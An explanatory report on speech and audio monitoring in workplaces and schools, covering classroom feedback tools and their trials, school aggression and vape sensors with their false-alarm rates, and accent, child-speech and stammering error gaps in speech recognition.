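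These devices also change who does the monitoring, because the person recording is often an ordinary employee and may be recording a manager. Someone who expects a dispute over bullying may have good reason to want a record. But the recording also captures colleagues who didn't consent, and the audio is stored in a personal account, where the employer can't secure or delete it.

Researchers had already measured workplace conversation without recording any words. The sociometric badge, developed at MIT, hangs around the wearer's neck. An infrared sensor detects other badges in front of it, a radio signal roughly measures distance, a motion sensor tracks movement, and a microphone registers whether the wearer is speaking. Together these show who talks to whom and for how long.

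The best-known result comes from *The Impact of the 'Open' Workspace on Human Collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018), in which employees at two corporate headquarters wore badges before and after a move to more open offices. The companies had removed walls to get people talking, but face-to-face interaction fell by about 70% in both cases, and people sent more electronic messages instead. The badges counted a conversation only when the wearers faced each other, so they could have missed people chatting side by side at a long desk, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. A survey of employees' impressions could not have measured the drop as precisely, and the finding didn't require anyone to judge an individual.

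Evidence that badges raise productivity is weaker. *The New Science of Building Great Teams* (Pentland, 2012) describes a bank's call centre where badge data suggested that teams did better when their members talked more outside formal meetings. The manager responded by letting each team take its coffee break together, which is a kinder use of monitoring data than ranking the teams. The average time to handle a call then fell by 8% overall and by more than 20% in the lower-performing teams. The 20% figure probably overstates the effect of the shared break, because low results are partly bad luck and the worst teams tend to improve somewhat anyway. Pentland also chaired the company that sold the badges.

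### How common is audio monitoring?

Surveys of workplace monitoring seldom give a separate figure for speech. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) reports that thousands of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. In its examples, one employer timed a pharmacist's phone calls and appointments, and a college administrator read a teacher's comments on students' essays. Both employers were monitoring communication, but neither example involves software that analyses speech.

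In a 2007 American survey, the American Management Association and the ePolicy Institute asked 304 companies what they monitored. 16% recorded phone conversations and 9% monitored voicemail, while 45% tracked the time employees spent on the phone and the numbers they called. The same share tracked what employees typed, their keystrokes or their time at the keyboard. Recording calls was already a familiar practice, but companies were nearly three times as likely to monitor keyboard use as to record calls. The survey is far too old to show how many employers now run recordings through software. In 2007, recording a call usually meant that a person might listen to it later.

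Newer figures are often less useful for this purpose. In a survey published in 2023 by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, 19% of people believed that an employer had monitored them. The survey grouped calls with emails, files and messages, so it can't show how many of those people an employer had listened to. People also can't report monitoring they don't know about.

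The most reliable figures therefore cover single industries or products. In the British call-centre survey, most agents had their voices recorded constantly, and the known restaurant counts are 500 for Patty and 100 for Riley. These figures can't be combined into a national rate. Speech monitoring seems to be normal in call centres and still fairly rare at restaurant counters. It is hardest to count in offices, because an employer that bought a meeting assistant to take notes may not regard it as monitoring and would probably not report it in a survey.

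## What are schools listening for, and does it help?

Schools use speech monitoring for two largely unrelated purposes, giving teachers feedback and detecting emergencies. Some teachers record their own lessons and get an automatic report on who talked and what kinds of questions they asked. Some schools also mount microphones in toilets and corridors to detect fights, gunshots or calls for help. The lesson reports resemble call-centre scoring, except that the teacher starts the recording and reads the result. The sensors analyse far less speech, but pupils have no say in whether the sensors pick up their voices.

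### Reports on a teacher's own lessons

A teacher using TeachFX, an American product, starts an app on a phone or tablet and teaches as usual. Within a day, the teacher receives an email with a link to a report. It contains a full transcript, the teacher's talk time, the pauses left for pupils to answer, pupils' longer contributions and a word cloud of frequent terms, according to *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, by Demszky, Liu and colleagues. *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021) describes a research tool called TalkMoves, which also counted pupils' one-word answers and how often the teacher waited at least three seconds.

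The reports are a cheap substitute for a human coach who observes lessons. A coach costs over $3,000 per teacher per year, according to *AI-enhanced coaching* (Hill, Malamut and colleagues, 2026). Only about 40% of American schools give teachers access to one.

Talk time tends to surprise teachers. In Hill and colleagues' original data, teachers did about 81% of the talking. EdSurge's *Will Teachers Listen to Feedback From AI?* (2023) quotes an Atlanta teacher who learned from TeachFX that she "talked too much" and cut her share to half. TeachFX's founder told EdSurge that in 100,000 hours of classroom audio, the average pupil spoke for seven seconds an hour. In a class of 25, that would be just under three minutes, or 5% of the hour, which is hard to reconcile with the 19% pupil share in Hill's data. Silence could explain some of the gap, because time pupils spend writing at their desks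 counts towards the hour but not towards talk. The microphone may also have missed many of the pupils.

Detecting types of question is harder than timing speech, because the software has to classify each sentence. Maths teachers distinguish funnelling questions, which steer pupils towards one answer ("What is the slope of this line?"), from focusing questions, which ask them to explain their thinking ("What do you think Kara means?"). Demszky and colleagues trained a language model to tell the two apart, using about 2,500 teacher utterances labelled by hand. The model classified 90% of a separate set of 200 correctly, but a model that never flagged a focusing question would have scored about 75%, because three-quarters of the examples in the data were not focusing questions. When the trained model flagged a focusing question, it was right 80% of the time, but it found only 55% of the focusing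 questions.

Speech recognition software works less well on children's speech, and classrooms are noisy. In the lessons that Demszky and colleagues analysed, the software transcribed 41% of pupils' talk on average. In some places the transcript showed only that the software had detected a pupil's voice. Twelve of the 13 teachers they interviewed said that inaccurate transcripts put them off using the feedback.

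Who can read a teacher's feedback matters as much as what it contains. TeachFX keeps each teacher's feedback private, according to Education Week's *Teachers Ask Better Questions With Feedback That’s Frequent, Personal, and AI-Generated* (2023). Three of the 13 teachers interviewed were still hesitant about data privacy or a link to their evaluations, and a coach said his colleagues wondered whether principals or parents could get access. Their concern is reasonable because the privacy is a company policy. A principal can always ask a teacher to share a report, and the teacher may feel unable to refuse. The recordings also contain children's voices, which raises separate legal questions.

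Teachers have good reason to share the tool's feedback with at least one other person. Twelve of the 13 teachers said having a coach or a group of colleagues helped them to trust and use the tool. In 2024 Hill and colleagues had nine coaches hold 41 conversations with teachers using M-Powering Teachers, a similar platform built at Stanford University. Coach and teacher could click on a flagged question and read what the pupils said next. One coach noticed that pupils often gave no reasoning in response to a teacher's focusing questions, so coach and teacher searched the transcript for the cause. Over half of the coaches said the platform saved them time, though two said it saved less than they had expected.

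The same reports would be a poor way for a district to grade its teachers. Teachers choose which lessons to record, so a nervous teacher could record only the good ones. The software misses nearly half of the focusing questions, and poor classroom acoustics would lower a teacher's score, much as a misheard accent lowers a call-centre agent's. These errors do little harm when a teacher can disregard them, but they would matter a great deal in a pay review.

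### Do the reports change teaching?

The first randomised trials took place online, which suits the software because it can often tell whose device a voice came from. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and Hill, 2023) reports a trial with 1,136 instructors on an online programming course, half of whom received an email reminder to look at their automatic feedback. The feedback covered uptake, which means building on what a student has said by rephrasing it, adding to it or asking a follow-up question. Uptake rose by 13%. In a second trial, with mentors who taught school students one to one, it rose by 10% and the mentors' own talk fell by 5%.

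Demszky and colleagues ran a tougher test in ordinary Utah classrooms from October 2022 to March 2023. The trial randomly split 523 TeachFX users into two groups. Both got the standard report, and the treatment group also got feedback on focusing questions, on a page in the app and in a weekly email. The researchers excluded people who taught subjects other than maths and science, had no class of their own or made unusable recordings, which left 224 teachers and 1,509 lessons. Losing over half the sample can undermine a trial, but the losses were similar in both groups, and the researchers did the manual filtering without knowing who had received the feedback.

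Teachers in the treatment group asked 4.6 more focusing questions an hour than the control group's 22.6, an increase of 20%. That is a large increase for an email that only 53–65% of them opened in a given week. Some of it may be due to two experienced maths coaches, who chose which of the questions flagged by the software each email would praise. Far fewer teachers, around a fifth in most weeks, looked at the fully automatic page in the app.

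The researchers had expected pupils to talk and reason more in response, but found no significant change in either. Heather Hill, one of the researchers, told Education Week that this had puzzled them. Before the trial, lessons with more focusing questions had also tended to contain more pupil reasoning (a correlation of 0.61). But teachers may find it easier to ask these questions when a class is already confident and talkative. If so, asking more of them in a quiet class would not produce the same discussion.

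The null result for pupils' share of the talk is firmer than the one for reasoning. Pupils did 16% of the talking in the control group, and the estimated effect was a tenth of a percentage point. Judging by the reported margin of error, the trial rules out a rise of more than about 2.5 points. For reasoning, the best estimate was an increase of 0.66 instances an hour on a base of 2.9, or about 23%, but the uncertainty ran from a small fall to a rise of more than half, so that result is better described as inconclusive.

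Another problem is that the same model flagged questions for the teachers and counted them for the researchers. Teachers could look through the flagged questions, so they may have learned the phrasing the model detects along with the skill. Something similar happened in a later trial with tutors. Three of them said they had stopped asking whether anyone had questions and started asking "what questions do you have?", the exact substitution the developers had written into the language model's instructions. The advice is decent, but a tutor can follow it without becoming more curious about the answers.

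*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later trial, which ran on Schoolhouse.world, a free online tutoring platform. Its volunteer tutors, mostly high school students themselves, prepare small groups for the maths part of the SAT, an American university admissions test. The trial covered two four-week courses in spring 2024, with 1,030 tutors and 7,443 learners. A third of the tutors got no feedback, and a third got feedback on their own talk. For the remaining third, the learners also saw how much of the talking their group had done.

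Tutors who received feedback invited learners' ideas 8% more often and built on them 9% more often, and learners' reasoning rose by 15%. The reasoning result is the most encouraging because it measures what learners said, not just what tutors did. Tutors never saw that measure, although feedback late in the course did encourage them to prompt for reasoning. But the gains were small. The 15% rise meant about one more instance of reasoning every four hours, or two or three over a ten-hour course, across the roughly four learners who typically attended.

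Feedback did not change tutors' share of the talking, which was 91.5% in the control group. In interviews, 14 of 17 tutors recalled acting on their talk-time figures, mostly by trying to say less and draw learners out. Ten said that getting learners to engage was the hardest part of tutoring. When learners don't answer a good question, the tutor usually ends up explaining the problem again. Showing learners the figures as well made no further difference to how people talked, perhaps because each learner saw only the group's total. One learner, Noah, said he gave up on the number because it still showed the group talking too little even when he spoke up more.

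There is little evidence on whether pupils learn more. The Utah trial measured talk, not test scores. On Schoolhouse.world, learners in the control group scored about 66% on practice tests, and the estimated effect of feedback was a drop of half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a gain of about half a point but not much more, although four weeks is a short time and the tests varied from one session to another. An earlier pilot on the same platform found better practice scores when tutors and learners both got feedback, but tutors also talked more, and the designers wanted them to talk less.

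Help during the session may work better than a report afterwards. Demszky and colleagues cite a trial in which a live meter of who was talking raised students' share of the talk by 13–14% in one-to-one tutoring. In another trial, novice tutors received expert-style suggestions as they taught, and their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. A teacher with a class of 28 has less attention to spare for a screen than an online tutor with one student.

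Some teachers skip the specialist platforms and paste a transcript into a chatbot. Hill tried this with ChatGPT 5.1 on three maths lessons that experts had already rated as poor, middling and good. Its analysis closely matched the experts' on the poor lesson and was furthest off on the good one. It marked the teacher down for accepting different answers to questions that had more than one correct answer, and recommended step-by-step directions that would have made the work easier and less valuable. Three lessons can't establish a pattern, and newer models may do better. If the pattern held, the chatbot would give its worst advice to the best teachers, and a new teacher might not know enough to ignore it.

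### Microphones in toilets and corridors

The sound sensors are usually part of a device that schools buy to catch pupils vaping. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in a spring 2026 survey of American administrators, 31% said their schools used chemical and acoustic monitors in bathrooms and locker rooms. Only 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered that question, so the true figure could be seven points higher or lower. The question also covered chemical and acoustic devices together, and many of those schools may have no microphone switched on.

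A leading product is the Halo, a ceiling-mounted disc from a subsidiary of the communications company Motorola. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Schools are using surveillance tech to catch students vaping* (2024), 90–95% of Halo sensors go to schools, and the sensors do not record audio but can send a text alert when noise rises. 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector* reports that the Halo 3C version has a microphone that listens for aggression, gunshots and keywords such as a call for help.

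Of these three quite different functions, spoken keywords are the closest to the phrase spotting used in call centres. When somebody says a chosen word, the device alerts staff to the location and announces that help is on the way, according to the trade magazine SDM. A pupil cornered in a toilet could use this without reaching for a phone, and it requires no guess about anyone's mood. Schools can also choose keywords for their own purposes rather than the pupil's. Keierleber (2025) reports in *Vaping Is ‘Everywhere Now’ in Schools* that county health workers in Lancaster, South Carolina, spent more than $150,000 on about 70 sensors from another maker, Triton. Officials chose them partly because they could identify "aggression", loitering and "keywords associated with vandalism". A pupil complaining about vandalism would presumably use some of the same words as one planning it.

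"Aggression" means different things in different products. Day Wireless' *HALO Smart Sensor 2C*, the product sheet for one Halo model, describes detecting fights and loud noises in places that are usually quiet. That is close to a noise meter, and its triggers are easy to predict. Software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence is more ambitious and looks for strain in the voice. This is a form of speech emotion recognition, which European Union law now restricts in schools.

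### The 2019 tests

In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica tested Sound Intelligence's aggression detector, then in use in hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons, more than 100 of them in the United States. Kao and Gillum explain in *Methodology* how it worked on a Louroe Electronics microphone. Dozens of times a second, the software converted the sound into a set of features, such as pitch and roughness. A model trained on labelled examples then scored each set from 0 to 1 for aggression. If the score stayed above a set threshold for long enough, the device raised an alarm. The model did not use loudness, because it depends on how far the speaker is from the microphone.

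The journalists fixed the equipment to ceilings at two high schools, in New York City and Connecticut, and recorded 40 pupils aged 15 to 18. In about two hours of group games such as Pictionary, with no real or acted aggression, the detector raised 565 false alarms, or nearly five a minute. Shouts and screams set off 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. Kao and Gillum caution that a school wouldn't see this rate in normal operation. Few corridors are as loud as a game of Pictionary, although school canteens might be.

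Pupils were also asked to act out scenes in pairs and to scream aggressively. Listeners judged which of the recorded screams sounded convincing. This allows a comparison between sounds the detector should have caught and sounds it shouldn't have.

| Sound | Triggered the alarm | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive screams and shouts | 30 | 65 | 46% |
| Other screams and shouts | 17 | 50 | 34% |
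| Coughs | 4 | 11 | 36% |
| Laughter | 16 | 54 | 30% |
| Singing | 3 | 16 | 19% |

An aggressive scream was only somewhat more likely to trigger the alarm than a cough. That result could easily be due to chance, because it includes only 11 coughs, all from one pupil with a chest cold, but the detector didn't do much better in a larger comparison between aggressive screams and other screams. It tended to miss high-pitched shrieks, which a frightened teenager may well make. Sound Intelligence said the device might not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks may resemble the recordings of crying babies that it had labelled as not aggressive in its training data.

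In the paired recordings, all the ordinary speaking voices that set off the alarm belonged to girls, and two girls triggered it regularly. A school that relied on the device might send staff to the same two pupils every week because of how they normally speak. The device also misses quiet threats, because a bully who speaks softly produces none of the vocal strain the software looks for, and no threshold setting would fix that.

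The screams were acted, and real ones may sound different. Sound Intelligence accepted that the detector was imperfect but called it a valuable early warning system when properly calibrated. Kao and Gillum did not compare it with teachers and pupils, who also misjudge noises they hear through a wall. The tests are seven years old, and audio software has improved greatly since then. They are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well any product on sale today performs.

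### Why most alarms would be false

A much better detector could still produce mostly false alarms because real incidents are rare. Suppose a school has 40 microphones that each run for 35 hours a week, or 1,400 microphone-hours in total. Suppose also that there is one real incident a week, and that the system detects 90% of real incidents and raises one false alarm for every 50 microphone-hours. It would then produce 28 false alarms a week and an average of 0.9 correct alerts.

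False alarms per week = 1,400 / 50 = 28

True alarms per week = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (28 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

The vendor could truthfully advertise 90% detection even though 97% of alarms would be false. Improving detection to 100% would raise the share of real alarms only to 3.4%. To make half of the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut false alarms to about one per 1,560 microphone-hours, a 31-fold reduction. The school could also raise the share by choosing where to keep microphones. If half of the incidents happen in toilets, and ten of the 40 microphones are there, keeping only those ten would produce 7 false alarms and 0.45 real ones, so about 6% would be real. However, the school would then miss every incident elsewhere.

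Whether 3% is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. If a member of staff spends five minutes on each, 29 alarms take under two and a half hours a week, and many schools would gladly spend that time to interrupt a serious assault. The same rate is harder to accept for gunshot alarms, because shootings are far rarer than fights and a false alarm can bring armed police. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a 2025 case in Baltimore in which camera software mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon, and police pointed guns at a 16-year-old and handcuffed him. A microphone that mistook a slammed locker for a gunshot could plausibly lead to a similar response.

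The calculation also assumes that staff keep responding to alerts. In Montgomery County, Maryland, administrators at some schools called their Halo sensors useless. One reported more than 500 alerts in a school day, according to The Baltimore Banner, and others blamed flushing toilets and perfume. The district had approved two million dollars for the sensors, according to Fox 5 DC's *High school vape sensors trigger 'thousands' of false alarms at MCPS schools*. The complaints were mainly about vape alerts, but the same sensors can also send an "aggression" alert in response to loud noise. Administrators who have learned to ignore the vape alerts will probably ignore the aggression alerts too.

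Minneapolis has fuller records. Keierleber found that 29 Halo sensors in four schools sent more than 45,000 alerts between September 2024 and April 2025, an average of 412 per school day. *Unproven Vape Detection Tech Expands Surveillance in Schools, Threatening Privacy* (Whitney, Wu and colleagues, 2025), written partly by campaigners against the sensors, reports just over 20,000 for the school year from the same district's data. Neither article explains the difference, but both totals are far more than staff could follow up. The two high schools received nearly 93% of the vape alerts but recorded fewer than half of the disciplinary cases for vaping, which fits Keierleber's suggestion that their administrators were overwhelmed.

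Those records show very little about sound, because about 99% of the alerts were for vaping or smoking. But they show what schools may do with an alert that identifies a place but not a person. One Minneapolis middle school suspended two pupils after staff worked out that they had been in the toilet when a sensor went off. Both denied vaping. An alert for shouting wouldn't identify who was at fault either, since the pupil who shouted might be the victim.

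Independent testers have looked more closely at the chemical sensors than at the microphones. IPVM, a research firm that tests surveillance equipment, found that Halo sensors generally do detect vapour, though some alerts arrived more than 20 seconds late. That delay matters less for vaping than for a fight. Pelco's sales page for the Halo, *Help create safer spaces with gunshot detection*, promises that the device can distinguish gunfire from fireworks and backfiring cars. Whitney and colleagues call the claims about gun safety speculative. Ray and Boitey want vendors to publish error rates and third-party tests before a district buys. The useful number for a school would be false alarms per microphone per week, measured in a school full of teenagers.

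### A microphone that someone else can use

Even an accurate sensor puts a networked microphone in a room where people expect privacy. Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia was 16 when he found Halo sensors while exploring the wireless network at his high school near Portland. According to the listing for his DEF CON hacking conference talk, *Unmasking the Snitch Puck* (2025), one turned up on eBay a couple of years later and he got the chance to examine it. An attacker could take over the device, listen in live, switch off its detection and send fake gunshot alerts. Motorola has since issued an update to fix the flaw.

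Motorola says the Halo flags sounds as they happen and stores no recordings. That may be true as long as nobody has tampered with the software. The update protects only the schools that install it, and somebody may find another flaw. Some Halo models have no microphone, so a school that mainly wants to stop vaping could buy one of those.

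## How well do these systems handle accents and dialects?

Union representatives in British call centres suspected that scoring software penalised some accents, but had no test results to confirm it. Researchers have measured accent gaps in speech recognition for years. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so word choice couldn't explain it.

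Scott and colleagues ran a smaller test in 2022 on products from four of the same companies. Sixteen people from the Pacific Northwest read single words aloud, each placed in the same sentence. WER averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could shift its average considerably. The products also differed more than the groups did. Amazon's system had a lower WER on its worst group (13%) than Apple's had on its best, white speakers (14%).

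### Fourteen accents in one test

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful recent test for call centres. The researchers had 156 people with 14 English accents play agents and customers in unscripted service calls, and annotators transcribed all 128.6 hours by hand. The researchers then ran 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the recordings. The recordings were previously unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

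| Accent | Average WER of the 12 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% | 16.6% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 9.4% | 33.0% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% | 17.4% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% | 19.1% |

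Each of the 12 models made more than twice as many errors on its worst accent as on its best. Even the lowest error rate for Scottish speakers, 11.1%, was slightly higher than any model's error rate for general American speakers.

A more accurate model helps everyone, but it may not help everyone equally. Nvidia's Canary-1B v2 had an average word error rate (WER) of 11.2%, and its WER was 126% higher on its worst accent than on its best. Nvidia's Parakeet v3 had a lower average WER of 9.2%, but a larger gap of 148%. (The paper's text gives the gaps as 26% and 48%, which do not match its table.) Parakeet would still be better for a Scottish agent, because its WER on Scottish speech was 12.1%, compared with Canary's 14.3%. The ratio between the worst and best accents matters more when a manager ranks agents against each other.

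The ranking of accents is less certain than the existence of a gap. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, and nine of the ten African American speakers were women. Australians may have come out ahead of Americans just because of who took part. Beck and colleagues work for AppTek, a speech-technology company, although the 12 models came from other developers. Most of the speakers were in quiet rooms at home, so a busy call centre would probably produce more errors, and an ordinary phone line might too. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that phone compression degrades women's voices more than men's.

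The way an employer sets up the software can matter as much as the speaker's accent. Most of these models work on short stretches of audio, so a person or a program first has to cut a ten-minute call into pieces. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had an average word error rate (WER) of 10.7% when people cut the calls by hand and 42.9% when software cut the same calls every 30 seconds. The best model in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% however the researchers cut the audio.

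An agent's score also depends on how customers speak. If agents are scored on whether they solved the customer's problem, the evidence may be the customer saying "that's brilliant, thanks". An agent with a general American accent who takes calls from Glasgow could lose marks because the software misheard the callers. Comparing scores by agents' accents would not reveal this.

### How a word error becomes a missed phrase

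Suppose that agents must say "We may record this call" every time, and that the software searches the transcript for those five words. Suppose also that each word has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happens to the words around it. The chance that the whole phrase survives is then:

Chance of an intact phrase = (1 − WER)⁵

General American: (1 − 0.071)⁵ ≈ 69%

Singaporean: (1 − 0.148)⁵ ≈ 45%

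If an American agent and a Singaporean agent each took 800 calls a month and said the phrase on every call, the software would miss it on about 250 of the American agent's calls and about 440 of the Singaporean agent's. A 7.7-point difference in WER would become a 24-point difference in apparent compliance.

This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. They tend to cluster where somebody coughs or two people talk at once, which leaves more phrases intact. If every error were part of a completely lost sentence, the software would transcribe 93% of the American agent's phrases and 85% of the Singaporean agent's correctly. WER also counts added words, which may fall outside the phrase. But people tend to mumble a sentence they say 40 times a day, and the software could get a phrase with an unusual product name wrong more often than the formula predicts. An employer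 can find the true figure by listening to a few dozen calls on which the software reported the phrase missing.

A program that doesn't require the exact words will miss fewer phrases, but it will also more often credit agents who said something else, so it suits a greeting better than a legal disclaimer.

### Has the gap been closing?

Newer speech recognition systems have not consistently narrowed the accuracy gap between accents, though developers often expect larger models and more training data to close it eventually. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, it compared the word error rate (WER) for a standard American or southern English accent with the WER for the accent that had the highest average. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and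 shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. In one of those, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with each of the latest releases until it returned to its average for the whole period.

Some new systems were far worse than older ones for particular speakers. For people with an accent influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, the word error rate (WER) was 65 points higher with MMS, a system that Meta released in 2023, than with a version of Whisper. Meta designed MMS to cover many more languages, so switching to it from Whisper would not be a typical upgrade. But a company that switched supplier could still have made its transcripts useless for some staff while the overall accuracy looked acceptable.

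Metzger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of accent variety. The usual tests include standard American English, so developers check that a new model hasn't become worse at it, but they may never notice that the model has become worse at other accents and dialects.

Most call centres would probably see better results than the study reports, because it concentrates on the worst accent in each dataset and most of the speakers learned English as a second language. With only sixteen systems, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would not count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in the other six gaps. Still, the results show that the next release can't be counted on to close them.

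*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial and open systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube. The lowest word error rate was 7.0% for Indian English, 12.4% for Singaporean and 23.7% for Scottish. It included no standard accent recorded in the same way, so these figures can't separate the effect of accent from that of background noise. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models came first on five of the six accents.

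One of those models, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, was also in the AppTek test, so the results can be roughly compared. Its WER on Scottish speech was 11.1% in the role-played calls and 24.3% on YouTube. On Indian English, it was 10.3% in the calls and 7.0% on YouTube. "Scottish" and "Indian" evidently cover a wide range of speakers and recordings, so a buyer can't apply a single WER for an accent to a workforce.

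Error rates also vary widely between products on the same recordings. On one set of Indian English recordings, Microsoft's Azure service had a word error rate of 33.0% and Qwen3-ASR had 7.0%. On the Indian speakers in the AppTek calls, Whisper large-v2 had 33.0% and its successor, large-v3, had 11.9%. For an employer with many Indian staff, changing the recogniser might help more than any other remedy.

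### Which features of a dialect cause errors?

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined separately how a feature of grammar and a feature of pronunciation contribute to bias in speech recognition. The grammar of African American English lets speakers leave out "is" or "are" in some present-tense sentences, as in "She happy". Its speakers also often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes", as do many other English speakers. Mojarad and Tang ran five speech recognisers on 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African Americans.

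In sentences without a dropped consonant, the word error rate (WER) was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when "is" or "are" was missing, or about one extra wrong word in every seven to ten. Dropped consonants made the software more likely to get the affected word wrong, but they raised the WER of the whole stretch of speech by about three points at most, and in most of the systems this increase disappeared under stricter analysis. When both features occurred together, their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two.

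This seems to conflict with Koenecke and colleagues' finding that the gap was just as large on identical phrases, which pointed to sound as the cause, but that comparison could not have revealed a grammatical effect because identical phrases have identical grammar. Dropped consonants are also much more common than missing verbs. Mojarad and Tang didn't measure vowels, which Scott and colleagues associated with errors, and they measured dropped consonants only roughly. Two human coders agreed on only 60% of a sample of cases, and the software that classified them for the study agreed with one coder 64% of the time and with the other 41%. Such classification mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

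The five recognisers were small or old. The most accurate was the smallest English version of Whisper, with a word error rate of 28.5%, so current products should do much better overall. It is less clear whether they would also handle a missing "is" better. Among the systems that came in two versions, the larger or better-trained one made fewer errors in total but did not consistently handle either dialect feature better.

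### Children and people who stammer

Children have higher voices and less consistent pronunciation than adults. In the YouTube tests by Tu and colleagues, the best WER was 17.9% for English-speaking children and 13.5% for older adults. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports WERs of 5% to 50% for the best current models, depending mostly on how noisy the recordings are. A WER near the top of that range would fit the Utah trial described earlier, in which the software transcribed only 41% of pupils' talk.

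Placing microphones closer to speakers could help considerably. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a study of preschool classrooms in which the lowest word error rate (WER) for children aged three to five was 57.8%. In another study, where teachers and children wore microphones, the WER was 15.0% for children, almost as low as the 14.7% for adults. The first study used older kinds of model, so microphones can't account for the whole difference. A phone on the teacher's desk is far from the back row, but fitting 28 pupils with microphones would be expensive and would record far more of their private talk.

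Researchers have also tried to train models to handle the noise. *SimClass* (2025) used a game engine to generate artificial classroom audio, because real recordings of lessons are scarce. A model trained on this audio had word error rates of 26.3% and 31.7% on two sets of classroom speech. Adding some real lessons to the training lowered these to 19.6% and 28.5%, which is still at least one error for about every five words. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) instead tries to pick out the utterances that the software has probably transcribed correctly, so that people can check the rest. That makes sense for research, but a lesson report that left out the doubtful utterances would presumably leave out the quietest pupils most often.

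When someone who stammers says "I I want to go", a correct transcript could record either those words or the intended ones, "I want to go". *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 models on stammered speech against both kinds of transcript. The lowest word error rate was 13.9% against the intended words and 17.2% against the words as spoken, with a different model achieving each. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 16.1% and 25.0%, respectively.

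An employer checking whether an agent gave the right information needs a transcript of the intended words, while a hearing about what somebody said needs the words as spoken. Some errors are serious for both purposes. Whisper transcribed one speaker's "you're you're you're a bully" as "your your bullet". A school searching transcripts for mentions of weapons would flag that sentence and miss the complaint about bullying.

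Timing can cause problems before the software recognises any words. Lin and colleagues point out that systems often treat a long pause as the end of a person's turn and cut off people who are still trying to speak. STAMMA's *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility* (2025) surveyed 356 people who stammer, and 24% of those who described their last call to a business had had problems with an automated voice menu. STAMMA, a British charity that campaigns for people who stammer, approached its own members first, so the true rate may be lower. One caller repeated a 14-digit tracking number about ten times and ended up in tears. Callers fared no better with human agents and other staff, who talked over 31% of callers, and 14% of callers had somebody hang up on them.

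The survey was about customers and phone menus, but call-centre scoring would count the same pauses as silence. STAMMA also warns businesses that fraud checks based on hesitation may wrongly flag people who stammer as lying.

### Words that nobody said

A recogniser can also write down words when nobody has spoken. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of background hiss and room noise with no speech. It produced words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for every one. It also produced words for 97.0% of 600 music clips, so hold music could add false words to a call transcript.

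Whisper adds words to silence for the same reason that speech recognisers turn a mumble into a plausible phrase. They predict likely words even when the sound contains little information. A typical example is "thank you for watching". A restaurant system that counted courteous phrases could therefore credit a worker with a "thank you" when the microphone had picked up only the noise of an extractor fan.

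Clips without speech are an extreme test, and such errors are much rarer in ordinary recordings. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips whose transcripts had words where there was no speech, or one word repeated many times. These made up 2.9% of clips from meetings and 0.4% of clips from companies' conference calls. These errors affect some speakers more than others. According to Zolkepli, in 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech from a collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented text was more common for people who paused longer.

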